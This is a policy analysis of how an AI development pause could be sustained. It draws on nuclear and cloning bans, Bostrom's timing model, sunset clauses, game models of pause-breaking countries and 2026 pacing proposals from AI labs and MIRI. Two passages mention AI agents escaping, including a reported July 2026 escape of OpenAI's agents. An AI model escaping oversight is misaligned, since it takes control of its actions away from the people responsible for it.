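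Strict rules are only one reason the United States has built so few nuclear reactors. Companies completed only two of the reactors they began building there between 1978 and 2023. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially changes regulators made during construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost.

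AI Impacts estimates, though, that even at South Korean prices, American reactors would produce electricity for about $60 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $70 for gas, so many companies would have chosen gas under lighter rules too. Three plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa also shut before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive, according to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). California's ban probably prevented less than its length suggests, because most other states had no such ban and still gained hardly any new reactors.

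Restraint on nuclear power is weakening now that data centres need more electricity. The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed nuclear plants. Regulators have begun several dozen rule changes since a presidential order in May 2025 (Martucci, *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, 2026). They have also approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor (Fletcher, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, 2026). In California, a bill introduced in February 2026 would let the state approve newer reactor designs (Bloomberg Law, *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch*, 2026).

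Taiwan changed course even faster. It shut its last working nuclear plant in 2025, and in November 2026 its voters voted to abandon the phase-out, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026). The plant could restart in two years.

Germany is better evidence that restraint can last despite serious harm and expense. AI Impacts cites research that found that closing half of the country's nuclear reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs, while the benefits from less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only $0.2 billion. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off much of Germany's gas supply, the country delayed the last closures by only a few months.

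### Human cloning

Since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but bans can't fully explain why, because the United States has no federal law against it.

The ban on human cloning is weak evidence that a ban could hold back AI for as long, because cloning is dangerous and few people want it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar record in humans would mean many failed pregnancies. Infertile couples also have other ways to have children. A company that cloned a person would gain little and be condemned worldwide, whereas a company that built a much better AI model could sell it to millions of customers.

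### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch superintelligence, if they care only about their own lives. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. His basic model assumes people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, while a failed launch would kill everybody at once.

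If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, launching now would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of failure was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, it can be better to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and let r be the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's solution is to launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

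(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Until then, another year of research is worth more than the lives lost by waiting. If the risk is already below this level, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The table gives some waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
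| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should wait longest when the risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is fast, the wait is soon over, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom also models people who care less about the distant future, expect life to be better after the launch or dislike gambling with their lives. These changes lengthen or shorten the delays, but most delays remain modest unless the risk is high and research is slow. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can test the system itself. Bostrom then often recommends developing it quickly and pausing before full deployment. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, that pause lasts no more than 1.3 years in any of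 his eight scenarios.

The short delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's people a year, because most people are not yet old. The lower rate is more relevant to a short delay, since the people who lose their lives to it are those who die before it ends. Using 0.75 per cent in his formula lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years when the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

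In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Counting future people can reverse the result. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Bostrom's own argument from two decades ago that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. He deliberately leaves future people out of his new paper, and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

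### Can a mistaken pause be undone?

Advocates reply that they can prevent an endless pause by saying in advance when development should resume. PauseAI would wait for a broad consensus that developers can build frontier AI safely, but it also describes the condition as "provably safe AI", which could take far longer. California's ban has had a stated condition from the start, and no one has met it in fifty years.

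Advocates can also argue that a government can lift a mistaken pause later, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights. But lifting the pause would not bring back the people who died during it, about 600 million in ten years at today's death rate. Superintelligence probably could not have saved all of them, since new treatments would take time to test and distribute.

Lifting a restriction doesn't always restore what it stopped. No commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. *What Does It Take to Reopen a Nuclear Power Plant?* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that engineers trying to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan have run into corrosion, equipment repairs and supply problems. AI companies could probably recover more easily from a short pause, since their engineers would stay in practice.

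The losses from a mistaken pause build up year by year, so a government that notices its mistake after two years can avoid the losses of the next eight. If a released model enables a catastrophe, noticing the mistake may not help at all. The argument for pausing first is therefore strongest for a short pause that somebody can end, and it gets weaker the longer the pause is likely to last.

### Inertia stops at the border

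Inertia makes a standing rule easier to maintain in the country that adopts it, but it doesn't restrain developers elsewhere. While the United States was building almost no reactors, France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity to 70 per cent. China and India are now building dozens of reactors between them.

Suppose ten developers in ten countries each have a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking a pause. If inertia cuts the chance in one country to 0.2 per cent, the pause's chance of lasting ten years rises only from 37 to 40 per cent. If a single law governed all ten developers, they all obeyed it, and it had a 0.2 per cent chance of ending each year, the pause's chance of lasting ten years would be 98 per cent.

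Foreign developers are less of a threat if they are far behind. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of Western rules on vaccine development. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines sooner. But those vaccines were less effective, because the best medical research was in the West. A country far ahead in AI might similarly be able to hold back for a while without losing its lead.

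Inertia also weakens a pause that relies on a fixed compute limit, because the limit restricts less every year unless somebody lowers it. California's ban on new reactors, by contrast, prohibited the same thing in 2026 as in 1976.

A pause is most likely to become permanent if it covers every country and inspectors enforce it well, because AI development then cannot continue anywhere. Bostrom sees much less danger of a permanent pause when a leading company slows down by itself, since its pause ends once a competitor catches up.

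## Do sunset clauses and renewal votes make restraint harder to keep?

If California's legislators had put an end date in their 1976 ban on new reactors, their successors would have had to decide every few years whether the lack of a waste site still justified it. Supporters of an AI pause could offer a sunset clause to people who fear that the pause would never end, but the pause would then lapse the first time supporters failed to win a renewal vote.

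Legislators can renew a temporary law forever or repeal a permanent one within a year. But passing anything through a legislature is so difficult that it matters a great deal whether a law expires or continues when they do nothing, as Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation*.

In the US Senate, for example, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to move it forward. Suppose a pause passes with exactly 60 votes, and its support later slips to 55. A standing pause would survive, because its 45 opponents are 15 votes short of repealing it, but a pause with a sunset clause would lapse, because its supporters are five votes short of renewing it. Just 41 senators can protect a standing pause, but renewing a temporary one takes 60 every time. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats expectations about what will happen at the deadline as just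 as important as the renewal itself.

American politicians have understood since 1789 that an end date makes a law harder to keep. That year, the first Congress debated whether a tax on imports should have one. Elbridge Gerry, a congressman from Massachusetts, warned that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a repeal. The supporters of the end date won. Gerry's argument gives someone who wants a pause on AI to last a reason to oppose an end date, because a president or house that supported the pause could block its repeal but could not renew it alone.

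Alexander Hamilton relied on the same asymmetry when he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations. He expected a coalition bent on building a dangerously large army to find it harder to stay together through repeated votes than to win once. The army has survived more than two centuries of these votes, but repeated votes are much more dangerous to a policy whose majority is narrow or short-lived.

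The default also matters less where fewer people can block a decision. In a single-chamber parliament with simple majority rule, 51 votes out of 100 are enough to renew a pause or to repeal it. A sunset clause then mainly determines which side has to secure time for a debate.

### Ten renewals

Suppose a pause with a sunset clause comes up for renewal once per legislative term, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing. The pause would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals (0.9^10). A standing pause with a 3 per cent chance of repeal in each term would have a 74 per cent chance of surviving ten terms.

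These figures leave out the chance that the pause becomes law. Suppose, for illustration, that the standing version has a 30 per cent chance of passing, and that a sunset clause doubles this to 60 per cent by winning over doubters. The chance that a pause passes and then survives all ten votes is then 21 per cent with the sunset clause and 22 per cent without it. A sunset clause can therefore make up for a lot of fragility if it makes a law easier to pass.

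The table gives the chance that the pause has passed and is still in force after a given number of renewal dates.

| Renewal dates so far | With a sunset clause | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 28% |
| 5 | 35% | 26% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% |
| 20 | 7% | 16% |

Until the tenth renewal, the version with the sunset clause is more likely to be in force than the standing version. Over the first eleven terms, it would be in force for 4.1 terms on average, compared with 2.8 for the standing version. The standing version is better only for a pause that has to last a very long time.

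The result depends heavily on the advantages assumed for each side. If the sunset clause did nothing to help the pause pass, the pause's overall chance of lasting through ten renewals would be 10 per cent instead of 21. If renewals succeeded as often as in the historical cases (41 of 43, mostly in quiet years), the chance would be 37 per cent.

Renewal has a mixed record elsewhere. American states passed many sunset laws in the late 1970s to make legislators review government agencies, but *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* reports that legislators rubber-stamped most renewals. Congress has been less predictable with tax breaks. Gersen notes that it extended a credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring, but let a tax break for legal services provided by employers expire in 1992.

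### Do sunset clauses help a law to pass?

A legislator might want a pause this year but worry about being unable to repeal it later. In Dziuda and Loeper's (2018) *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, a model of lawmaking, today's policy becomes tomorrow's status quo, so a vote for a law also gives that law an advantage in later votes. A sunset clause removes that advantage, which should make it easier for doubters to vote yes.

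A sunset clause should also make opponents less determined, because a temporary law costs them less in total. If a pause costs an AI company 1 unit a year and the discount factor is 0.96, a permanent pause costs it 25 units in present value, and a five-year pause costs 4.6. A company certain that the pause would lapse after five years would therefore have less than a fifth as much reason to fight it.

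If the company instead expected a 90 per cent chance of renewal every five years, the pause would cost it 17.3, and the sunset clause would do much less to reduce its opposition. This makes it hard to use a sunset clause to pass a lasting pause, because opponents will give up most of their resistance only if they think the pause has a good chance of ending.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether sunset clauses increase support for a law. In autumn 2019, they asked 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law about either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. They also varied whether it had no end date, expired in 2025, or had a sunset clause that depended on an evaluation of its results.

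On average, sunset clauses did not increase support. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but conservatives were no more willing to support liberal ones. Liberals who read a conservative law with a sunset clause also thought better of its sponsors' intentions and were more confident that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Underhill and Ayres suggest that liberals may care more about evidence or about the two health problems in the study, but they leave these hypotheses for others to test.

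However, Underhill and Ayres cite research by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* appears to describe the same research, a study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress that found "qualified support" for the theory that a time limit softens opposition.

The experiment isolates the effect of the clause because the researchers randomly assigned which version each participant read. But the participants were members of the public, who had nothing to bargain over and no party leader to please. The study of Congress covers real decisions, but sponsors choose which bills get a sunset clause. A simple comparison will overstate how much the clause helps if sponsors add it mainly to bills that are already close to passing, and understate it if they add it mainly to bills in trouble.

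Sunset clauses might also help bills pass Congress for budget reasons that wouldn't apply to a pause. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, explains that an end date lowers the official cost of a tax cut, which helps it get past budget rules. The number of expiring tax provisions rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred a decade later. A ban on large training runs doesn't face this budget problem, so a sunset clause would have to win votes by reassuring people. The experiment found such reassurance only among liberals reading conservative laws. If conservatives saw a pause as a liberal measure, an end date might not win many of them over.

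### What happens at a deadline

Kysar argues that temporary laws attract more lobbying than permanent ones, because a threat to let a law expire is more believable than a threat to repeal it. The beneficiaries of an expiring tax break have to keep paying lobbyists and contributing to campaigns. A member of Congress who was asked why such tax breaks weren't made permanent reportedly replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead.

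Most of the organised money in votes on tax breaks supports renewal, but the companies with the most to spend on an AI pause would probably want it to lapse. Each deadline would give them another chance to buy the outcome they want, and the supporters of restraint would have to match their spending every time, as in Harstad's model of forests.

A sunset clause gives supporters some relief from repeal attempts between deadlines. Gersen points out that opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing a three-year law in its second year, when they can block its renewal for less a year later. There are exceptions, such as the Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which Congress repealed three years into its five-year term. If the deadline is ten years away, opponents will at first fight the law as if it were permanent. A short sunset clause therefore concentrates the political fight in a few months,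 which supporters can prepare for but cannot move to a better time.

A renewal vote may come due at a bad time, as it did for the ban on offshore drilling. Legislators might also be too busy to renew a law. In a 1992 study that both Gersen and Kysar cite, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. Kysar imagines a Congress that plans to renew a tax law in the autumn but has to deal with a terrorist attack instead.

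A temporary law can also lapse even though hardly anyone wants what replaces it. Kysar's example is the US estate tax, which Congress had suspended for 2010. Suppose a majority at the end of that year wanted to tax only estates above $3.5 million. If procedural obstacles stopped them from agreeing on a bill, the old threshold of $1 million would return, even though most of them preferred the suspension to that threshold. Similarly, a legislature that wanted to loosen a limit on training runs could end up with no limit because its members could not agree on a new one.

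Some legislators use deadlines because missing them has unpleasant consequences. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) compares the result to a game of chicken, in which each side waits for the other to give way. In 2011, a ratings agency downgraded American government bonds and cited such brinkmanship over fiscal policy. A deadline puts equal pressure on both sides only if both dislike what happens when it passes. Opponents of an AI pause would be happy to see it lapse, so at every renewal they could demand exemptions or a higher limit.

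A deadline could make a pause stronger in one respect. Even a pause with no expiry date needs regular votes to lower its compute limit, and legislators can put those votes off for years if nothing forces them to act. A sunset clause sets a date by which they must discuss the limit, and they can add a new limit to the renewal bill. A sunset clause is therefore less of a handicap for a compute limit than for a rule that never needs updating, like the ban on Antarctic mining.

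Late renewals are a more serious problem for an AI pause than for a tax break. According to Kysar, Congress often misses the deadline for extending tax breaks and makes the extension retroactive. It didn't do so for the research credit in 1996, so companies got no credit for research they had paid for during the previous year. Congress could still have compensated them later. If a pause lapsed for a week and a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, no retroactive law could remove the copies. Legislators can sometimes avoid a gap with a short extension, though that also needs a majority. In late 2005, Congress extended parts of the Patriot Act for three months while it argued about a longer renewal.

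### Learning before the next vote

The main argument for sunset clauses is that legislators know more when they vote again. Gersen compares the clauses to funding a new company in stages, which lets investors abandon it if it does badly. A second decision is most valuable when the first was likely to be wrong. If the first was probably right, a sunset clause mostly gives opponents another chance to overturn it.

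Gersen thinks temporary laws particularly suit newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a danger that has just been in the news, and politicians may be unable to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them respond at once and leaves the long-term decision until people are calmer. After an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, a legislature could impose a one-year halt without deciding what the rules should be in 2040.

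Kysar replies that people also underestimate risks. They discount evidence against what they already believe, put too much weight on immediate losses, and tolerate dangers they have grown used to. Regulators fought for decades to restrict lead, asbestos and cigarettes, which were already part of everyday life when people learned how harmful they were. If AI is more like asbestos than a passing scare, a renewal vote held after the alarm has faded will replace a good decision with a worse one.

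Governments face the same uncertainty when they negotiate treaties. Gersen cites a model by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which uncertainty can lead negotiators to make an agreement in several stages. For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a pause will benefit it by 1 per term and a 40 per cent chance that it will harm it by 3. The expected loss is 0.6 per term. With a discount factor of 0.85 per term, the expected loss from a permanent pause would total 4, so the government would refuse to join.

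Now suppose the pause lasts one term, and by the end of it the government will know whether it benefits. It can expect to lose 0.6 in the first term, but it will renew only if it benefits. That gives it a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 in every later term, which is worth 3.4 today. Joining is therefore worth 2.8, so the government signs.

This works only if the government learns something during the first term. A pause would reveal little about the systems it kept developers from building. But safety research could continue, and Gersen expects temporary laws to be most useful for gathering information when they leave time for such outside research. A government could also protect itself by joining a standing treaty that it may leave on short notice, which would give it the same way out without requiring all the other members to sign again. But it would have to leave openly and take the blame,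 whereas a government that wants an expiring treaty to end can let the renewal talks fail.

### Will companies prepare for the end date?

Gersen expects companies to make fewer costly changes in response to a rule if they think it will soon lapse. An AI developer facing a three-year pause would probably keep its training team and building sites, whereas one facing a permanent pause might sell the sites and move its engineers to other work. Legislators would then see few signs that the industry was adapting to the three-year pause, and might conclude that it was failing and let it expire. Gersen notes that legislators could in this way end a law just when they should extend it.

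The uncertainty persists even when renewal is routine. In its annual report for 2007, General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision might expire at the end of 2008, although Congress had extended it all four times it had previously been due to expire.

Whether companies would stockpile chips depends on how likely they think the pause is to end. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will bring in 15 if the pause lapses on time, or 6 from running existing models if it is renewed. Building it early pays only if the chance of a lapse is above 44 per cent. If nearly everyone expected a renewal, companies would have little reason to build early.

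Building the data centre also gives the company nearly twice as much reason to lobby against the pause. Before it builds, it gains 5 from a lapse, because it would earn 15 and spend 10. Once it has spent the 10, a lapse is worth 9 more to it than a renewal. Expectations can therefore become self-fulfilling, because companies that expect a lapse build more and then lobby harder for one, while companies that expect a renewal do less of both.

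Companies would gain little by stockpiling chips long before a pause ends. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a dollar spent on chips two years before the end would buy 45 per cent as much computing power as a dollar spent on the last day. Companies would do better to prepare buildings and power connections, which take years, and order chips as late as manufacturers allow. Inspectors should therefore expect a rush of orders in the final months.

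Short terms can also discourage investment that would make a pause work better. Kysar cites an argument that companies invested too little in alternative energy because the tax subsidies for it were temporary. A company that makes monitoring devices for AI chips would face the same problem. It might not pay engineers for years of development if its only customers could disappear after a vote next year. A standing pause, or at least one that outlasts the project, would give it more confidence.

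*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. Developers might keep some safety tests they had adopted during a pause, but the least cautious developer would be legally free to stop using them once the law lapsed.

### An end date that protects the country that complies

A country that keeps to a pause while its rival cheats is exposed only until it restarts its own development. In Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a follower, the leader restarts when it detects the follower's secret programme and responds, or when the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. A fixed end date therefore limits how long the leader can keep to the pause while the follower cheats.

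Suppose the pause is meant to last two years. A follower that starts cheating after 12 months needs 8.6 months to catch up, so it overtakes the leader in month 21. If inspectors take ten months to find the programme, they are too late. A follower that starts cheating after 18 months needs 7.1 months, but the leader will resume development after six, so the follower can no longer overtake it during the pause.

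In Gan's main example, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter a breakout until month 18.9, by which point catching up takes 6.9 months. If the pause is scheduled to end within the next 6.9 months, any later breakout will start too late to succeed before the restart. By this reasoning, a pause of up to about 26 months has no unprotected period. A three-year pause leaves an unprotected period of nearly 13 months, from month 18.9 to month 31.8.

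| Version of Gan's example | Longest pause without an unprotected period |
|---|---|
| Main example | 25.8 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 30.9 months |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 19.3 months |

Each length is the last month in which monitoring works plus the shortest response window the countries can tolerate. The lengths depend on the same invented payoffs as the rest of the model.

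Cheating late in a pause could be well worthwhile, and Gan doesn't claim otherwise. The payoffs in the game describe a breakout that has time to succeed, so they don't apply if the pause ends first. A follower that starts cheating after 18 months will have done six of the 7.1 months of work it needs by the restart, and will begin the open race almost level with the leader.

The protection also disappears if the countries renew the pause. If they extend it at month 24, a follower that began cheating at month 18 overtakes the leader a month after the extension. A leader deciding whether to extend the pause must therefore consider that its rival may have been cheating for months. An end date offers no protection if everybody expects the parties to postpone it, but keeping to it means giving up whatever a longer pause could have achieved.

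In Gan's simulations, ending a pause on schedule instead of extending it adds fairly little risk. The risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race, 27 per cent if both countries pause for one year, 7 per cent if they pause for two and 2 per cent if they pause for three. If AI development takes twice as long to finish after the pause, ending the pause after two years instead of three raises the risk more, from 10 per cent to 26 per cent. These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI can also remove the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

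### Which pauses suit a sunset clause?

Kysar recommends standing laws in most cases but makes exceptions for emergencies and experiments. In an emergency, legislators have a sensible end date, because the law can lapse when the emergency is over. A six-month halt while investigators study an escaped AI system is a good example. It needs no renewal if the investigation finishes on time, and people who would reject a longer halt may accept a short one.

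A pause that should last until developers can show that their systems are safe has no natural end date. A law should expire when it starts to do more harm than good, and Kysar doubts that legislators can predict when that will be. If they set the date too early, supporters of the pause have to win another vote for every year the safety research is late.

The renewal example shows roughly when a sunset clause is worth the extra votes. It assumes that each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and that a pause without the clause has a 3 per cent chance of repeal over the same period. For a pause that needs two renewals, the clause is worth adding if it raises the chance of the pause being adopted from 30 per cent to at least 35 per cent. For one that needs ten, the clause must raise that chance to at least 63 per cent. The required increase is larger where a small group can block a renewal,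 and smaller where a simple majority decides.

Some laws work only if people can count on them. Kysar's example is Social Security, the American public pension system, which would make little sense if it expired every ten years, because nobody could plan a retirement around it. A long international pause is somewhat similar. Governments would give up military advantages expecting their rivals to still be holding back years later, and a rival whose legislature had to reapprove the pause every year could offer little assurance of that. Gersen adds that temporary laws are especially risky when majorities are unstable, since the legislators who vote on renewal may want something quite different from those who passed the law. A government that expects to lose the next election can set its pause to expire well after that election, so that its successor would have to repeal the pause to end it early.

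## Which rules would make an AI pause easier to keep?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the letter didn't ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

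In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a common pace immediately, without waiting for the federal government. They also urged the companies to keep working together until safety research was clearly ahead of the race for capability.

### Proposals from two weeks to forever

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety. He would start by putting independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with each other, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

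In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a waiting period instead of a pause. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, for 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

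A law requiring such waits would need no renewal votes, because each new model would trigger another wait. But the waits would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

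The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day wait. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous AI, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

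On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and companies could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

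Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe stricter measures that the United States could impose by itself with almost no preparation. It could start by forbidding companies to improve their best models. Later, it could instead require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research, or let them do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Independent assessors might eventually enforce a cap on the existential risk each company creates, such as 1 per cent a month. Lifland and colleagues argue that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and steal.

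| Proposal | What it restrains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
| Amodei's waiting period | The same | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Until companies show adequate safeguards for each limit |
| AI Futures Project's domestic pause | Improving the best models | Until other measures are ready |
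| Plan A | AI development in the United States and China | 2035 to 2040 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | No end date |

The American and Chinese governments have done much less. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence supports putting independent evaluators in AI companies. The White House also announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around a Chinese state visit in September 2026. A hotline might stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

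Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

### How long would a pause have to last?

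Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. How long a pause needs to be depends on how much safety researchers can learn during it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

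Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that scales the danger from every later model by e^(−S). With the usual 5 per cent of a company's computing power, a month of research adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. But returns diminish, so 20 times as much computing power makes the research only 2.7 times as fast.

A 12-month pause at the start of the period could therefore achieve a lot or fairly little. The table applies Gan's formulas, assuming development proceeds as usual afterwards.

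| What companies do with their computing power during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| There is no pause | 75% |
| Use all of it to serve customers | 57% |
| Keep safety research at its usual 5 per cent | 40% |
| Give safety research what capability research was using | 15% |
| Use all of it for safety research | 9% |

The 40 per cent is an input to Gan's calculation, not a result of it. The AI Futures Project estimated it for a system of risk caps, and Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause to work out how productive safety research is. By the same formulas, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months from Amodei's waiting period would at best reduce the risk from 75 per cent to around 60 per cent, if safety research kept its usual share.

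A regulator might want to cap the risk at about 5 per cent a month. Without any safety research, the last model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet that cap. Reducing the danger that much takes at least 17.2/a months, where a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's estimate. That is 17 months if the estimate is right, 34 if research is half as productive, and more than 14 years if it is a tenth as productive. These are minimums because they assume companies use all their computing power for safety research.

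If a rival again needs 12 months to catch up, the leader can take at most 30 months in total, 18 for development and 12 for delay. It can meet both the risk cap and this deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as estimated. Legislators who write both a safety condition and an end date into a pause may therefore be setting requirements that cannot both be met.

The best plan Gan finds is to do safety research first and develop AI later. A company would spend up to a year on safety research alone while its stock of chips kept growing. Computing power quadruples in a year in the scenario, so after a full year the company could develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. With a full year of research first, the plan stays under the cap if research is at least 69 per cent as productive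 as estimated, and at exactly that productivity it leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way, so these lengths are only illustrations. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 per cent, and anyone who agrees with that estimate has much less to gain from the same year of delay. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, think even five years might not be enough. They would plan for a pause of decades and let world leaders end it sooner if safety research went well.

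### A treaty without an end date

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes the agreement "of unlimited duration", so the parties would not have to renew it. They would hold a review conference every three years, but if a conference ended in deadlock, the ban would continue.

Amendments need the consensus of an executive council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore keep the ban in force against the other's wishes. Under *Article XIV* of a different version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every member country must accept an amendment, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the executive council has recommended the change. If each country had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would have a 98 per cent chance of passing with two countries, but only a 15 per cent chance with 191, the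 membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The MIRI draft's ban continues if nobody acts, but keeping its compute limit up to date is much harder. The limit has to keep falling as methods improve, and any lasting change needs the council's approval, which either the United States or China can veto. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body can lower the limit at once, but the reduction lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the version on the book's website, the council can make technical changes by majority vote.

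The parties could also agree at the start to cut the limit to a third of its level every year unless the council voted to stop the cuts. Deadlock would then make the pause stricter instead of looser. But if bans on research slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would be 12 times stricter than necessary after three years, and one country could block a correction.

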